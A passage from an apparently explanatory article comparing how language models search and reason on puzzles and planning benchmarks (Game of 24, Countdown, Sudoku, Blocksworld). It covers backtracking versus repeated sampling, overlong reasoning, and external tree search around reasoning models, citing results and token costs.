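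Chen, Li and colleagues offer several possible explanations for the myopia. The models may be unable to carry values back through a long text, or they may have learned shortcuts such as reacting to obvious threats. Ignoring deep nodes could also be sensible if the models often predict distant boards wrongly. In an external search such as RAP, the program rather than the model passes every reward back up the path, so deep results affect the choice even when they are wrong.

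### One long chain or many short ones

A model could use the tokens it devotes to backtracking to make fresh attempts instead. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) compared these two approaches with equal computation on Sudoku and on Countdown, a version of the Game of 24 in which the target varies. For each game, they trained one small model on complete depth-first searches, including the dead ends, and another on correct solutions only. The first model searched within a chain of up to 4,096 tokens, while the second generated many separate answers and counted as successful if any was correct.

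Separate answers did better than backtracking on Countdown and worse on Sudoku. One reason may be the quality of the training examples, since the depth-first search used to produce them solved only 57% of the Countdown games but 98% of the Sudokus. The backtracking model for Countdown copied that search's inefficient order, whereas the model trained only on solutions usually needed fewer than ten attempts. Backtracking did about as well as separate answers when the researchers removed one intermediate step from the training examples, so that the model had to work it out without writing it down.

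Measuring computation instead of tokens also puts a long chain at a disadvantage. Each new token draws on all the earlier ones, so doubling the chain's length more than doubles the computation.

Reinforcement learning improved the backtracking models at every budget, apparently because they learned better ways to search than the ones in their examples. The other models became better at a single attempt but gained less from repeated attempts. These were tiny models, with 17 and 38 million parameters, each trained for one game. The results show that the better strategy depends on the task and the training, but they don't establish which is better for a large general model.

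*Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) tested existing reasoning models with prompts to skip their long chain of reasoning. With similar token budgets, a set of short answers was more likely to contain a correct one than a set of long answers, for most set sizes. Like all repeated sampling, this approach still needs a way to pick out the correct answer.

### Overlong reasoning and abandoned lines

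Reasoning models adjust the length of their reasoning to some extent. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1 writes shorter chains of thought for easier problems. On one set of mathematics problems, GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length, used 711 tokens on average and solved 24.7%. R1 used roughly ten times as many tokens and solved far more of the problems.

The adjustment is imperfect. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) shows R1 finding the correct product of two nine-digit numbers and then losing confidence in it during needless checking. In another example, the model took a wrong path early in a long chain on a competition problem and never recovered. These are individual cases, so they don't establish how often such failures occur.

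A model can also abandon a line of reasoning too soon. With 3, 4 and 9 left in the Game of 24, it might try two combinations, miss (9 − 3) × 4 and turn to another first step. This resembles pruning by a poor evaluator, except that the model can return to the abandoned step later. Chen, Li and colleagues cite *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (2025) on overthinking and *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) on underthinking. They suggest that models keep writing lookahead they don't use because nothing penalizes it.

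When a chain of reasoning gets stuck, starting a new one can help. A majority vote over several R1 chains raised accuracy on mathematics problems from 79.8% to 86.7%. The vote did not use tree search, though *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that Monte Carlo tree search could also complement long reasoning.

### Single chains on the Game of 24 and planning tests

By early 2025, reasoning models with one chain had overtaken trees built on ordinary models. *Inference-Time Computations for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2025) reports these success rates:

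| Model and method | Game of 24 | Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, tree of thoughts | 62% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, tree of thoughts | 69% | 19.9% |
| o1-mini, one chain | 77% | 48.3% |
| o1, one chain | 73% | 99.2% |

On Blocksworld, the trees also solved fewer problems than a majority vote over five ordinary chains, which solved 41.5% with GPT-4o and 52.1% with Llama. Llama's tree gained little beyond depth 4 and then did worse than a single chain as plans got longer. The researchers didn't run a tree on o1, so comparing o1 with the trees in the table means comparing models as well as methods.

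There appears to be no published Game of 24 result for a single chain from the newest models. Results from external tree search have improved, and *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) reports 81% with 15,300 tokens. Some researchers have moved to harder versions of the game. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) uses Countdown with six numbers, which gives 30,965,760 ways to order the numbers, place parentheses and choose operations, compared with 7,680 for four numbers.

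PlanBench, a common set of planning tests, is also becoming too easy for some models. According to *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash solved an average of 97% across four task types without help. GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6% alone and 91.6% in a system that plans with PDDL. These averages don't separate short plans from long ones, and PlanBench's Blocksworld tasks stop at 5 blocks and 16 steps.

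Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, used much harder tasks, with up to 477 blocks. They generated 45 new tasks of each of eight types, gave the models no tools and checked every plan with a program. In a second version, they replaced all the names with random strings:

| Planner | Solved, of 360 | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
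| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a classical planner | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA, a classical planner | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

Several of the models' plans had more than 200 steps, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729. But a long plan doesn't necessarily require a deep search. In Blocksworld, Gemini often just put all the blocks on the table and rebuilt the towers. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks in Spanner, where the actions are repetitive, but only 15 in Sokoban, where one bad push can make a puzzle unsolvable. Scorpion Maidu solved 22 of the Sokoban tasks.

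The results list the lengths of the plans that models found, not the share of tasks they solve at each length. For comparison, in an older benchmark, *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extended reasoning succeeded 63% of the time on tasks for which a classical planner needed about 40 actions on average. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) adds that counting solved tasks does not show how good the plans are.

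### An external tree around a reasoning model

A program can still build a tree with a reasoning model as its generator and evaluator, but the calls become expensive. The depth-10 beam search described earlier makes 276 generator and evaluator calls when each reply lists five proposals. If the model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning in each call, that adds 552,000 tokens, or about $28 at Astra's prices. A fair comparison would test the search against 27 separate chains of 20,000 tokens, which would cost about the same.

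Herr, Rocktäschel and Raileanu (2025), in *LLM-First Search*, ran external searches on o3-mini, a reasoning model, and on GPT-4o. In their own method, the program stores untried moves with their scores, but the model decides at each step whether to continue or switch to the best stored move. The success rates on the hardest tasks were:

| Search | Countdown, 7 numbers, GPT-4o | o3-mini | Sudoku, 6 × 6, GPT-4o | o3-mini |
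|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-first | 11% | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| Monte Carlo | 33% | 41% | 0% | 4% |
| Model decides when to switch | 47% | 79% | 2% | 25% |

The stronger model gained most when it controlled the search itself. The percentages are consistent with 18 or 19 games played five times each, so the samples are small. More importantly, the results include no single-chain result for o3-mini, so they can't show whether any of the trees helped.

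Other tests found higher success rates with a tree. In *PlanU* (2025), both RAP and tree of thoughts beat a single chain on Blocksworld, using a small model trained on R1's outputs. Hamm and Ajanovic's tree search solved about twice as many Blocksworld tasks as a single prompt to the same reasoning model. Neither result shows whether additional chains would have done as well with the same number of tokens.

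In studies that do control the budget, the token limit can restrict reasoning or cut off answers. *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (2026) compares tree search with repeated sampling at 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 generated tokens, but with Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode switched off because reasoning would use up much of the budget. *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) tests models trained by reinforcement learning, with a limit of 11,264 tokens. One model ran out of tokens before finishing its ordinary answers, which lowered the baseline and made the other strategies look much better.

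No published study appears to compare external tree search with repeated sampling of complete chains on planning tasks, using the same reasoning model with reasoning turned on and the same total number of tokens for both. Such a comparison would need to test several token budgets, since Ugadiarov and colleagues found that tree search can become less accurate at large budgets, including on the Game of 24. It would also need to measure how much the branches differ. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (2026) found that continuations from the same state often mean the same thing, on planning tasks as well as mathematics.
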